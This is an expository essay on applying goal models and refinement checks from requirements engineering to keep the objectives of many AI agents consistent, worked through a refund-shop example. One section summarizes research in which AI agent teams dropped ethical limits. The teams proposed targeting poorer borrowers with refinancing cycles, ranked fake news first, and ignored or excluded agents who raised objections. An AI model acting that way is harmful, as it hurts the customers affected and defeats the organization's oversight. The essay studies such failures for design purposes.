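# Writing consistent objectives for many AI agents in one organization with goal models

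## Why objectives for many agents can fail to fit together

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out delegated tasks by taking actions, such as answering a customer, changing a record or sending a payment. The obvious way for an organization to set objectives for several agents is to write one per role, much as a company writes job descriptions. Even when each objective makes sense for its role, agents that follow their objectives faithfully can together produce a result the organization does not want.

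Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for before anyone builds it, has dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. Its main tool for this is the goal model, a graph that shows how goals break down into subgoals and who is responsible for each. Engineers developed these models for systems of people, devices and ordinary programs. Whether they also help with AI agents depends first on how often failures come from objectives that don't fit together.

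Vijoy Pandey, who heads Cisco's incubation arm Outshift, describes a business case in VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article that Outshift sponsored. A company assigns five agents to one sales deal. The sales agent pushes for the fastest revenue, the finance agent protects the margin, the legal agent checks contractual obligations, and the engineering and product agents build and test features. The deal can stall even when all five have the best information available for their roles. Presumably nobody told the agents how much margin the company would give up to sign earlier.

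Someone who inspected only the finance agent would find nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgment in autonomous AI systems, concludes from earlier research on accidents that interactions between controllers can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. Checking each component therefore cannot replace checking the whole system.

### How many agents organizations run

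Cisco is one of the larger cases. *Cisco is rolling out AI agents* (Estrada, 2026), based on an interview with the company's finance chief, Mark Patterson, reported that each of its roughly 90,000 employees would get a personal agent in the fiscal year starting at the end of July. The rollout began in August, according to *How Cisco gave 90,000 employees an AI agent* (McClellan, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. The figure is the number of employees with access, which gives little indication of how many agents work on the same task. Patterson mostly uses his agent to compare Cisco's results with those of its competitors, which is unlikely to interfere with anyone else's work.

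Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, predicts a much larger number, with the average global Fortune 500 enterprise using more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The announcement gives no method for predicting this ten-thousandfold rise. Gartner also sells advice on the problem it predicts, so the forecast is better evidence of what large firms are being told than of how many agents they will use.

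The same announcement reports that only 13% of organizations think they have the right governance for AI agents, and it recommends six steps:

- rules on who may build and share agents
- a central inventory
- identities and permissions
- control over the information agents can reach
- monitoring of their behavior
- staff training

None of the six covers whether the agents' objectives fit together. An organization could complete the whole list, know exactly which agents it has and what each may access, and still have a sales agent and a finance agent pursuing conflicting objectives on the same deal.

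There is a decent case for an organization to run fewer agents. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about one another, reviews comparisons of agent teams with simpler set-ups and concludes that the simpler one generally performs better on the same budget. But Pandey argues in VentureBeat that permissions keep agents separate, since a company cannot give its finance agent the access that engineering has. Agents also come from different vendors, each built on that vendor's own software. These reasons apply however capable a single agent is, and they hold for quite small companies too. For example, a shop may want the agent that chats with customers to have no power to send money.

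### What the Berkeley study counted

VentureBeat also reports that a Berkeley study traced roughly a third of the agent failures it examined to misaligned goals. If that were right, it would be the best evidence available that organizations need something like a goal model.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (records of what the agents in a team wrote and did) from seven popular frameworks for building such teams. One is ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a small software company. To develop their categories of failure, they closely analyzed 150 traces with expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then labeled the full set.

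The result was 14 types of failure in three groups. System design issues make up about 44% of the failures: agents disobey their task or role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history, or do not know when to stop. Verification failures, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly or not at all, make up about 24%. The remaining 32% or so are called "inter-agent misalignment", and this must be the third that VentureBeat refers to.

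Cemri and colleagues define six modes within that group. The largest, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between reasoning and action: an agent concludes one thing and does another. An agent working entirely alone could do that. Task derailment, at 7.4%, means that agents drift away from the task they had. The other four share the remaining eleven or twelve points:

- restarting a conversation for no reason
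- failing to ask for clarification
- withholding information
- ignoring what another agent said

The list does not include conflicts between objectives. The closest item is derailment, in which agents lose sight of one objective but no second objective opposes it.

So the "third" does not measure what VentureBeat uses it to measure. The mistake is easy to make because "misalignment" suggests conflicting goals. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making agent systems reliable through redundancy, makes it too, listing "conflicting objectives" under this heading. *ToMAS* stays closer to the definitions and describes agents that fail to track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

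The distinction matters because the remedies differ, as Pandey's examples show. In one, a customer needs a feature that supports 100,000 users at the same time, and the engineering agents build it for 100,000 users in total. Everyone wants the same thing, and one question at the right moment would have prevented the mistake. The sales agent and the finance agent, however, could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about the discount until somebody with authority over both decides what the company prefers. Outshift's headline result is that 75% of its staged debates among five agents ended with all five agreeing on the wrong outcome. This is a different problem, nearly the opposite of a conflict, because the agents gave way too easily.

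The Berkeley data also don't show that conflicting objectives are rare. Each team worked together on one benchmark task, and its agents had no separate interests like those a company gives to sales and finance, so conflicts had little chance to appear. The label given to a failure may also not identify its cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy that covers only communication, allows several labels per failure because several causes can interact. For example, a badly defined role may lead one agent to ignore another's input, but the trace would show only that the input was ignored.

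The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones surely repeat fewer steps and lose track of the conversation less often. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, since an organization of capable individuals can still fail if its structure is flawed. That argument is most convincing when objectives fit together badly, because a more capable finance agent protects the margin more effectively, which leaves the company worse off if the margin was the wrong thing to protect.

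*ToMAS* reviews research which found that written role specifications and standard procedures reduce failures of system design, but that inter-agent misalignment persists despite them. One use of a goal model is to produce better role specifications, so goal models can be expected to reduce the same design failures.

### An online shop and its goals

An online shop might use four AI agents to handle refunds. The support agent talks to customers and records their claims. The claims agent decides whether a claim is valid under the shop's returns policy. The payments agent sends the money. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud and can put a claim on hold until an employee reviews it. The shop's one objective for refunds is "valid refund claims are paid within 24 hours".

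Each agent also has an objective for its own role. The support agent should close conversations quickly, the claims agent should approve only what the policy covers, the payments agent should pay only approved claims, and the fraud agent should stop every fraudulent claim. A customer submits a valid claim at six on Friday evening. The fraud agent puts it on hold because the amount is unusually large, and the employee who reviews such cases comes back at nine on Monday. By then the customer has waited 63 hours, even though every agent acted according to its objective.

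To find this on paper before a customer does, a modeler has to turn the objective into a goal. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Guided Tour* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) defines a goal as an objective that "the system under consideration should achieve". The system includes the software and everything around it that takes part: the four AI agents, the customer, the reviewing employee and the bank. The objective is what the shop wants, in its own words, and the goal restates it in the model as something this whole system should achieve, maintain or avoid.

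Moving from one to the other forces some decisions. The 24 hours could start when the customer first complains or when the claim is complete, and a claim could count as paid when the money leaves the shop or when it arrives. In this shop, the clock starts when the customer submits the claim, "valid" means that the returns policy covers it, and "paid" means that the money has left the shop's account. A different shop could choose differently, but its support agent and payments agent must use the same definitions. Otherwise the support agent will promise customers one thing while the payments agent works to another, which is the same problem as with the 100,000 users.

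Paying valid claims within 24 hours is a goal to achieve. Paying out money only for approved claims is a goal to maintain, and paying fraudulent claims is something to avoid. The shop may also want customers to feel fairly treated. Requirements engineers call this kind of goal a softgoal, because it can be met to a greater or lesser degree but has no sharp test.

In this vocabulary, an agent is any active part of the system that can take on a goal. Van Lamsweerde's criterion is that it can choose how it behaves. The reviewing employee, the customer, and the four AI agents are therefore all agents, but the returns policy is not.

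A domain property is a fact about the world that holds whatever the agents are told to do. For example, if a transfer cannot be recalled once sent, no instruction to the payments agent will change that, so the fraud agent has to act before the payment. The lack of weekend review for held claims is a staffing decision that the owner could reverse, although it may look like a domain property. Modelers take some care over this distinction, because someone who records a wish as a fact will not assign anyone to make it true.

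Modelers build the graph by asking HOW and WHY about goals. Asking HOW leads down to subgoals. To pay valid claims within 24 hours, for example, the shop needs a complete claim from the customer, a timely decision, and a timely payment if the decision is positive. Asking WHY leads up to broader goals. The fraud agent holds large claims to avoid paying fraudulent ones. Avoiding those payments keeps losses low, which is a goal of the shop that is missing from its refund objective. Once both branches are in the same graph, a reader can see that the hold is on the path between a valid claim and its payment, and can ask how long a hold may last.

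Goal modeling does not have to start at the top, though van Lamsweerde says it is commonly misunderstood as a purely top-down method. He recommends starting from complaints and negating a known problem to get a first goal. This shop probably got its objective by negating the complaint "Customers wait days for their money."

He also describes two tests, from work that Kaizhi Yue published in 1987, that work well for instructions to AI agents. A specification is complete for a set of goals when it and the domain properties are together enough to prove every goal in the set. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. The support agent's instruction to close conversations quickly doesn't help achieve the refund goal, and it does harm if the agent closes a conversation before the customer has sent a photo of the damage. If the instruction serves some other goal, the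 shop should write that goal down; if not, the shop should remove the instruction.

Two methods, KAOS and i*, have shaped most of this work. In his 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, van Lamsweerde traces graphs of goals and subgoals back to problem-solving methods in early artificial intelligence. He credits Martin Feather with the first precise account, in 1987, of what it means to make one agent among several responsible for a goal. KAOS, which van Lamsweerde developed at the University of Louvain with Anne Dardenne, Stephen Fickas and others, took up both ideas in a 1993 paper. Its goals can be written in logic and checked, and its characteristic link is responsibility, which means that an agent commits to restricting its behavior so that a goal holds. The i* method goes back to work on modeling organizations that Eric Yu published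 the same year. It starts from the actors and records which actors depend on which others for a goal, a task or a resource. A KAOS model of the shop would make the payments agent responsible for paying approved claims in time, and the modeler would check whether the time limits for that and the other responsibilities add up to 24 hours. An i* model would show that the payments agent depends on the claims agent for a decision, and the modeler would examine what happens to the payments agent's plan if the decision never comes.

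### Four premises

Goal models are worth the trouble for an organization with many AI agents only if four things are true.

1. **Some failures come from badly fitted objectives.** The shop's Friday claim shows how that can happen. How often it happens in practice is unknown, and the Berkeley shares do not settle it in either direction.

2. **The methods find those objectives.** Van Lamsweerde reported from industrial projects that goal models had been quite helpful in identifying and resolving conflicting concerns. This is the testimony of an author of the method, about systems without language models in them.

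3. **They do so at the size of an organization.** The largest of the seven industrial models whose size he listed had 640 goals and 315 agents. Gartner's forecast for 2028 has nearly 500 times as many agents.

4. **Agents then act on what the model says.** Van Lamsweerde calls a goal a requirement when a single software agent in the planned system is responsible for it. When the responsible agent is a person or device in the surroundings, he calls it an assumption, because the software cannot enforce it and can only hope that norms, regulations or physical laws will see to it. An AI agent is software, so its goals ought to be requirements. But it receives them as text, and the commonest failure in the Berkeley study's misalignment group was an agent that reasoned its way to one action and took another. A careful modeler might put its goals down as assumptions.

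## Dividing one objective among several agents

The shop's goal is to pay valid refund claims within 24 hours, and none of its agents can do that alone. The owner therefore has to give each agent a smaller goal and make sure that meeting all the smaller goals is enough to meet the shop's goal.

Requirements engineers call this step refinement. They replace a goal with subgoals that, together with the domain properties, guarantee it, and repeat this until each remaining subgoal can be assigned to a single agent. In a goal model, an AND-refinement links a goal to a set of subgoals, and satisfying all of them is enough to satisfy the goal. An OR-refinement links a goal to several alternative sets, and satisfying any one set is enough.

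The shop could log and check each claim before paying it, or it could pay small claims at once and check them afterwards. These are alternatives under the same goal, and the choice between them depends on softgoals such as low losses or customers' sense of being treated fairly. Once the shop has chosen, every subgoal in the chosen set is needed.

An ambulance service also has to divide one objective among several agents. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde starts from the goal of having an ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes of a report. Somebody has to allocate an ambulance, somebody has to mobilize it, and the crew has to drive there. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier take their time limits from a standard for ambulance services. The service has 3 minutes to mobilize an ambulance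 that can reach the scene within 11 minutes.

### When a refinement is correct

Adding up minutes is only part of the check. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde sets three conditions on the refinement of a goal G into subgoals G1 to Gn, where Dom stands for the domain properties:

1. The subgoals and the domain properties together entail the goal: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G.
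2. They do not contradict one another: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false.
3. No subgoal is superfluous: if any one of them is left out, the others and Dom no longer entail G.

The subgoals and domain properties entail the goal if the goal holds in every possible course of events in which they all hold. The ban on contradictions is needed because contradictory statements entail everything, so a refinement that contained a contradiction would meet the first condition whatever the goal was. The third condition excludes instructions that are unnecessary for this goal, although they may well serve another.

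KAOS modelers write goals in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually, next or until something else happens. The formula P ⇒ ◊≤24h Q means that whenever P holds, Q will hold at some point within the next 24 hours. The refund goal then looks like this:

- Refund: valid claim submitted ⇒ ◊≤24h claim paid

The shop refines it into three subgoals:

- Log: valid claim submitted ⇒ ◊≤1h claim logged
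- Validate: valid claim logged ⇒ ◊≤19h claim approved
- Pay: claim approved ⇒ ◊≤4h claim paid

"Logged" means the claim is on the shop's list of open claims. The refinement also needs the domain property that a claim that is valid when the customer submits it stays valid. This property holds because the terms of sale, which the shop cannot change after a purchase, require the shop to judge a claim as of the moment it was submitted.

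Suppose a customer submits a valid claim at 6 p.m. on Friday. The claim is on the list by 7 p.m. It is still valid, so the Validate subgoal applies, and approval comes by 2 p.m. on Saturday. Payment goes out by 6 p.m. that day, 24 hours after the customer submitted the claim. The same argument works for a valid claim submitted at any time, so the three subgoals and the domain property together entail the refund goal.

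Without the Validate subgoal, the support agent logs the claim on time, but the claim goes no further. The payments agent has no approved claim to pay, so both remaining subgoals hold even though the customer never gets the money. Removing Log or Pay opens a similar gap at the start or end of the chain. Changing a time limit can also open a gap. If validation is allowed 20 hours, the limits add up to 25 hours, which is more than the overall objective allows.

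The domain property is easier to overlook. Suppose the terms judged a claim by the day somebody handled it. A customer submits a claim at 11:30 p.m. on the last day of a 30-day return period, and the support agent logs it at 12:15 a.m. The claim was valid when submitted but is no longer valid by the time it is on the list. The Validate subgoal covers only valid claims, so the claims agent may reject it. If it does, the claim goes unpaid even though all three agents have met their subgoals.

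An owner would probably miss this case without trying to prove that the refinement works. The property also has to be a fact, which the terms of sale make it here, and not just the shop's preference for how its claims agent should judge.

*From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) describes the same kind of link in a nuclear power plant. The plant should inject water when it loses coolant. The modelers refine this goal into injecting water when the water pressure is low, plus the statement that pressure is low exactly when coolant is escaping. If that statement is false, a system could respond perfectly to its pressure gauge and still miss a leak.

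A refinement can pass the test without being the best one. Limits of 2, 16 and 6 hours would also pass. The subgoals are sufficient but not necessary for meeting the objective. If logging takes five minutes and payment takes ten, the claims agent can take 23 hours to decide and the customer still gets the money in time. A shop that scored the agent only on its 19-hour limit would record a failure even though the objective was met.

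The condition about contradictions is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only one possible course of events in which everything holds. Suppose the shop adds the fraud agent's rule that a suspicious claim stays on hold until an employee reviews it. In a week without suspicious claims, the rule and the 19-hour limit both hold, so the refinement passes. A suspicious claim on a weekend would still make them conflict, and conflicts that arise only in some circumstances need a separate analysis.

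### Patterns that expose missing subgoals

Few shop owners will prove anything in temporal logic. Van Lamsweerde considers a general theorem prover heavyweight even for engineers, because it needs an expert user and gives no real clue to what went wrong when a proof fails. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) introduced a lighter method, in which someone proves a common form of refinement correct once and adds it to a catalogue. A modeler whose goals have the same form can then substitute them into the pattern and reuse the proof.

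The milestone pattern is the simplest. It refines "whenever P, eventually Q" by way of an intermediate state R:

- P ⇒ ◊ R
- R ⇒ ◊ Q

The refund refinement uses it twice, with "logged" and "approved" as the milestones. When the subgoals have deadlines, the deadlines add up.

The case pattern refines the same goal differently, and van Lamsweerde uses it to show how a pattern reveals something the modeler forgot. A railway divides its track into blocks, and the goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next. Two subgoals come to mind at once. The signal for the next block must eventually show "go", and a train on its block when the signal shows "go" must eventually move on. This looks complete, but the pattern has three parts:

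- P ⇒ ◊ R (the signal eventually shows "go")
- P ∧ R ⇒ ◊ Q (a train that is on its block at "go" moves on)
- P ⇒ P W Q (the train stays on its block unless it has moved on)

The W stands for "unless". The missing subgoal is that the train waits. If the train rolled back while the signal was red, the signal would turn to "go" for an empty block, and both obvious subgoals would hold even though the train made no progress.

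The proof starts from any moment when P holds. By the waiting subgoal, either Q happens at some point, which satisfies the goal, or P holds forever. In the second case, R eventually happens while P still holds, so Q follows by the subgoal for P and R together.

The shop needs this pattern for its Validate subgoal, which still involves the claims agent, the fraud agent and the reviewing employee. A modeler might divide it into two subgoals. The first is that every logged valid claim is cleared of suspected fraud within 15 hours. The second is that the claims agent approves a valid claim on the list within 4 hours of its clearance, for a total of 19 hours. Comparing these with the pattern shows that a third subgoal is missing: the claim must stay on the list until it is approved. If the support agent takes a claim off the list whenever it closes a conversation, the employee can clear a claim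 that the claims agent will never see again.

Software can also look for such gaps directly. FAUST, a tool van Lamsweerde describes, translates the goals for a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. The solver looks for a course of events in which all subgoals and domain properties hold but the parent goal fails. For the incomplete train refinement, FAUST found a case in which the train went back to the previous block. The search covers only a chosen set of objects and a limited length of time, so it can show that a refinement has a gap but not that it has none.

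A counterexample like this would be useful to an owner who cannot read the formulas, since they can follow a story about a claim logged at a quarter past midnight without knowing formal logic. But patterns and solvers only complete refinements of goals that somebody has written down.

### Anthropic's AI organizations

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents that divide up a job with an ethical side to a single agent running on the same model. Most of the researchers are at Anthropic, and their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

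They built two kinds of team. In the consultancy, agents play managers, specialists and interns, who exchange emails and answer a client's request for a business proposal. A communication director writes the final text. Each of the ten consultancy tasks is based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so every task offers a way to profit that a regulator had treated as unlawful. In the software team, a project manager splits the job into tickets and coding agents write the code. The coding agents communicate only by asking one another to approve their work.

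The software team had two tasks. One was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection that included fake news, which the researchers had given higher expected view counts. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed both tasks so that the team could not achieve the best business result and the best ethical result at once.

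Scoring differed between the settings. For the consultancy, seven language models from different providers graded each proposal from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their scores. The business score used criteria from consulting competitions, such as originality, savings and speed. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. It therefore measures whether a model keeps to its developer's standard, which is narrower than whether it acts ethically. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code on new data. They measured business performance by views and cost per patient, and ethics by the share of misinformation and of missed sepsis cases. They then rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.

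On average across the 12 tasks, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The difference was large in the loan task, where a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending within 18 months. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who kept extending and refinancing their loans. The single agent refused to target them and instead proposed products and advice to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through postal areas with household incomes below $45,000, steering them into 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. In a blog post on the work, Shen and colleagues give the single agent's scores as 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team's as 0.8 and 0.35.

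Refusals explain part of such gaps, since a refusal gets top marks for ethics. They also lower the business score almost by definition, because the business graders had to check whether a proposal had replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. Shen and colleagues therefore removed every refusal and compared the remaining proposals. The ethics gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so about 78% of it remained.

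People also rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. The single agent averaged 0.72 and the teams 0.38. Each proposal had only one rater, an online worker with no training in ethics, but the graders also rated the single agent higher than the teams.

The organization's structure had little effect. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, mixes of roles and email contacts. Hierarchies and hub-and-spoke arrangements scored slightly lower on both measures. Only the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics had a marked effect. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

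The model mattered far more. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safe behavior as an agent, most of the difference disappeared:

| Setting | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and teams were both more careful with Opus 4.5, but by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed. Teams also still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in the car plant and election tasks, which the consultancy average does not show. Sonnet 4 had gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails properly, which made its teams worse at business too. A team therefore does not necessarily behave worse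 than its members would alone, but good behavior by one agent is weak evidence that a team of them will behave well.

### Dropped goals and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts, one of which was how teams divided the work. Each agent handled a narrow subtask, and constraints not written into the subtask tended to disappear. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethics goal for the system as a whole.

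The brief for the news task set a target of five million views with less than 5% misinformation, which allows at most two articles out of 50. In one run, the single agent penalized misinformation in its ranking, and its list had 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views. In the matching run, the team's documentation listed minimizing misinformation as an aim, but its ranking code put articles with high misinformation scores first. The team's list had 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views.

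A refinement check is designed to find this kind of gap. Suppose the brief's limit is the parent goal, and the tickets ask one coder for a ranking script and another for documentation. Both coders could finish their tickets and the list could still be full of fake news, so the tickets don't entail the limit. The project manager would have to close the gap by adding a subgoal such as "an article with a higher misinformation score ranks lower" and giving it to whoever writes the ranking. That subgoal would also have helped if one agent built a list for moderators and the system used it as a list for readers, as may have happened here. The team called its product a misinformation detection and recommendation system, and ranking the worst articles first makes sense for a detector.

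The check might also have revealed the more basic problem that the two targets could not both be met with the articles available. Neither system met either target. If the domain properties had included this conflict, any refinement that guaranteed both targets would have contradicted them, and the manager could have asked the client which target to relax. But the agents usually discovered the trade-off only while doing the work, so it would usually not have been available to the check.

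The transcripts also point to a rival explanation, which a refinement check does not address. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but agents busy with their own subtasks ignored them and then left the objectors out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone would have ended the job. Among the coders, one agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm approved it without comment.

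In these cases somebody had the right goal in mind. A goal model can show beforehand that "a reviewer raises objections" does not entail "the proposal harms nobody" unless someone also has to act on the objections, but it cannot ensure that agents read their email.

The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed, because the researchers inferred both from transcripts and did not vary them separately. With Opus 4.5, most of the gap went away even though the consultancy still divided its work among specialists, so the division of work is unlikely to be the only cause, and the way agents treat the task and one another must matter a good deal. The gap on the news task stayed the same size, which fits the dropped-goal explanation better, but the sepsis teams divided their work in the same way and their gap closed. Shen and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that simple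 review-based fixes did not close the gap, as one would expect if agents can ignore reviewers' objections. A direct test would be to write the ethical limit into every ticket and measure how much of the gap remained.

The settings also differ in what the agents were told. The news brief stated the limit on misinformation, so a modeler who started from the brief would have included it in the goal model. The bank's request did not mention protecting borrowers. The bank asked for strategies it could defend against accusations of predatory lending, which is a goal about lawsuits. The single agent's concern for borrowers came from its training. An organization that relies on its agents to supply such goals has no parent goal to check the subgoals against, and it will not notice when a team loses one of these goals.

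### Goals that bind every agent

Even when an organization writes these goals down, they are awkward to place in a tree. The support agent is responsible for logging a claim and the payments agent for paying it, but all four agents are responsible for keeping customer data secure, staying within budget and being honest with customers, since any of them could fail to do so.

An organization can divide an objective by giving each agent its own version of it. Suppose the shop wants to spend at most $40 a day on language models. It can refine this goal into a limit of $10 for each agent, with the domain property that only these four agents spend money on models. The refinement is correct until the shop adds a fifth agent. The domain property is then false and the parent goal no longer follows, but the four existing instructions are unchanged, so reading them would not reveal the problem.

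Yijun Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, adapts an older method for finding such goals to AI agents. (This is not the Eric Yu behind i*, although the method uses i* models.) It looks for a V shape in the model: an ordinary goal at one tip, a softgoal such as security at the other, and at the bottom a task that affects both. The more softgoals a task touches, the more concerns meet at that point. In a media shop that served as the original example in 2004, tasks typically touched no more than two. For AI agents, the single task of calling a language model touches at least four:

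- security, because the input may contain hidden instructions from an attacker
- cost, because every call uses up paid tokens, the units of text that providers charge for
- reliability, because the provider may be down
- observability, because someone may later need to know why the agent acted as it did

Yu proposes moving each concern out of the individual agents and into a single piece of code, called an aspect, that runs before, after or around every task of a given kind. The paper gives 12 patterns for this. One checks each use of a tool against lists of permitted files, commands and websites. Another checks the remaining budget before every model call and records the cost afterwards. When several aspects apply to the same task, authorization runs before rate limiting, which runs before cost accounting, presumably so that an unauthorized call does not use up the budget.

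For the shop, this replaces four copies of the spending goal with two subgoals: every model call goes through the budget check, and the check rejects any call that would take the day's total above $40. Adding a fifth agent requires no new arithmetic as long as its calls also go through the check.

Yu applied the method to an open-source agent framework with 192 files and about 129,000 lines of code. Yu found some concerns scattered across many files and others that the code did not cover. This is good evidence that the problem exists in real agent software, but not that organizations get better results when their agents share such checks.

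The approach works best for goals that agents can violate only through a recognizable operation, such as opening a file or calling a model. Honesty is harder to enforce this way. The consultancy's loan proposal was only text, so a list of permitted files would not have stopped it. The honesty goal also has to be in the instructions of every agent that writes something a customer or colleague will read, and someone has to check the finished product as well as its parts.

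The refinement test shows that even that may not be enough. Suppose all four of the shop's agents follow the rule never to say anything they believe to be false. On Saturday morning, the customer from Friday evening asks about the refund. The support agent sees a complete claim on the list with no rejection, and answers that it is being processed normally. But the fraud agent put the claim on hold at seven the evening before and told only the reviewing employee, who is at home until Monday. The customer has been misled even though every agent was honest. The missing subgoal is that the support agent knows about every hold before it answers, which is possible only if the shop lets it see the fraud agent's list.

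## Which goals an agent can be made responsible for

The support agent misled its customer on Saturday because it could not see the hold. A modeler therefore has to check what an agent can observe and what it can change before giving it a goal.

In KAOS, modelers stop refining a goal only when a single agent can be made responsible for it. Several agents may be able to take on the same goal. In an example from Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, either the pilot or the autopilot could be responsible for reversing a plane's engine thrust after landing. Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, call a possible pairing of goal and agent an "assignment" and the pairing the modeler chooses a "responsibility".

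They also state that if the same operation carries out two goals, one agent must be responsible for both. "Pay approved claims within 4 hours" and "pay only approved claims" both govern sending money, so the shop can't give the first to the payments agent and the second to the fraud agent.

### What the agent must observe and control

Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an agent by the variables it monitors, the variables it controls, and a rule for choosing the next values of the controlled variables from what the agent has observed and done so far. Several agents may monitor the same variable, but only one may control it, so that agents don't interfere with each other. The shop's list of claims should therefore have separate fields. The fraud agent sets "flagged", the reviewing employee sets "cleared", and the claims agent sets "approved".

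A goal G is realizable by an agent ag if some such rule exists for which

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

Here RUN(ag) is the set of all courses of events that can occur when the agent follows the rule, and HIST(G) is the set of all courses of events that the goal permits.

Responsibility alone would require only RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G), meaning that the agent never violates the goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde explain the stricter condition with a mine pump that must be on whenever the water is high. A controller that operates the switch but cannot see the water level could satisfy this goal by leaving the pump on forever. But the goal also permits the pump to be off when the water is low, and the controller cannot tell when that is. Similarly, a payments agent that sees every claim but cannot tell which are valid could meet "pay valid claims" by paying every claim.

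The definition concerns what an agent could do. In practice an agent has several goals, and together they usually restrict it more than any one of them alone.

Nobody wants to go through every possible rule of behavior to test a goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent exactly when at least one of five conditions holds, and a modeler can check these by reading the goal. The shop could run into all five:

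| Why the agent cannot realize the goal | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot observe something the goal depends on | The payments agent should pay valid claims but cannot see validity | Add a record it can read and a goal that the record is accurate |
| It cannot control something the goal constrains | The claims agent should get valid claims paid but cannot send money | Make approval a milestone and leave payment to the payments agent |
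| The goal depends on the future | The fraud agent should hold only claims that the employee will later reject | Use signs that are visible now |
| Circumstances can make the goal impossible | The payments agent should pay within 4 hours but the shop's account may be empty | Keep a reserve, or allow an exception |
| The goal has no deadline | The claims agent should eventually approve every valid claim | Set a deadline |

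An agent can't be made responsible for a goal that depends on the future, because it can choose its next action only from what has already happened. For example, the gate at a level crossing should be open whenever no train will be in the crossing for the next few minutes. The gate controller can't detect this directly, but it can detect whether a train has passed a sensor some distance up the line, which is enough if trains never exceed a certain speed. Similarly, the fraud agent could hold large claims from new customers, assuming an employee would reject them. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, whereas the speed limit for trains is fairly dependable.

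An agent also cannot guarantee a goal that requires it to respond to a change at the instant the change happens. A train controller cannot guarantee that the doors are closed at every instant when the train is moving, because it reacts to movement only after observing it. The support agent has the same difficulty with "never tell a customer that a claim is proceeding normally while it is on hold", since the fraud agent might flag the claim while the message is being written. The shop can give the support agent the slightly weaker goal of reading the claim's status no more than a minute before answering and telling the customer what it was.

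If a goal has no deadline, an agent could postpone the work forever, and nobody could prove from a log of its actions, however long, that it had broken the goal.

When circumstances can make a goal impossible, the usual fix is to give someone else a new goal. An ambulance dispatcher cannot send an ambulance that will arrive within 11 minutes if none is near enough. Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest preventing such situations where safety is at stake, so they add the goal that every location always has an available ambulance within 11 minutes' reach. The dispatching software can't achieve this goal, so whoever plans the fleet is responsible for it.

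### Paying valid claims

The owner's first instruction to the payments agent might be "pay when the claim is valid". Written as a goal, with an hour already gone for logging, it is:

- valid claim logged ⇒ ◊≤23h claim paid

The payments agent reads the list and controls transfers, but validity depends on the returns policy, the date of purchase and the state of the goods, none of which it can see. Letier and van Lamsweerde's tactic for this is to replace what the agent cannot observe with an image of it that the agent can observe. A second goal, which they call an accuracy goal, then requires the image to match the original. In the shop, the image is the "approved" field:

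- Pay: claim approved ⇒ ◊≤4h claim paid
- Accurate approval: a logged claim gets the approval mark within 19 hours if it is valid, and never if it is not

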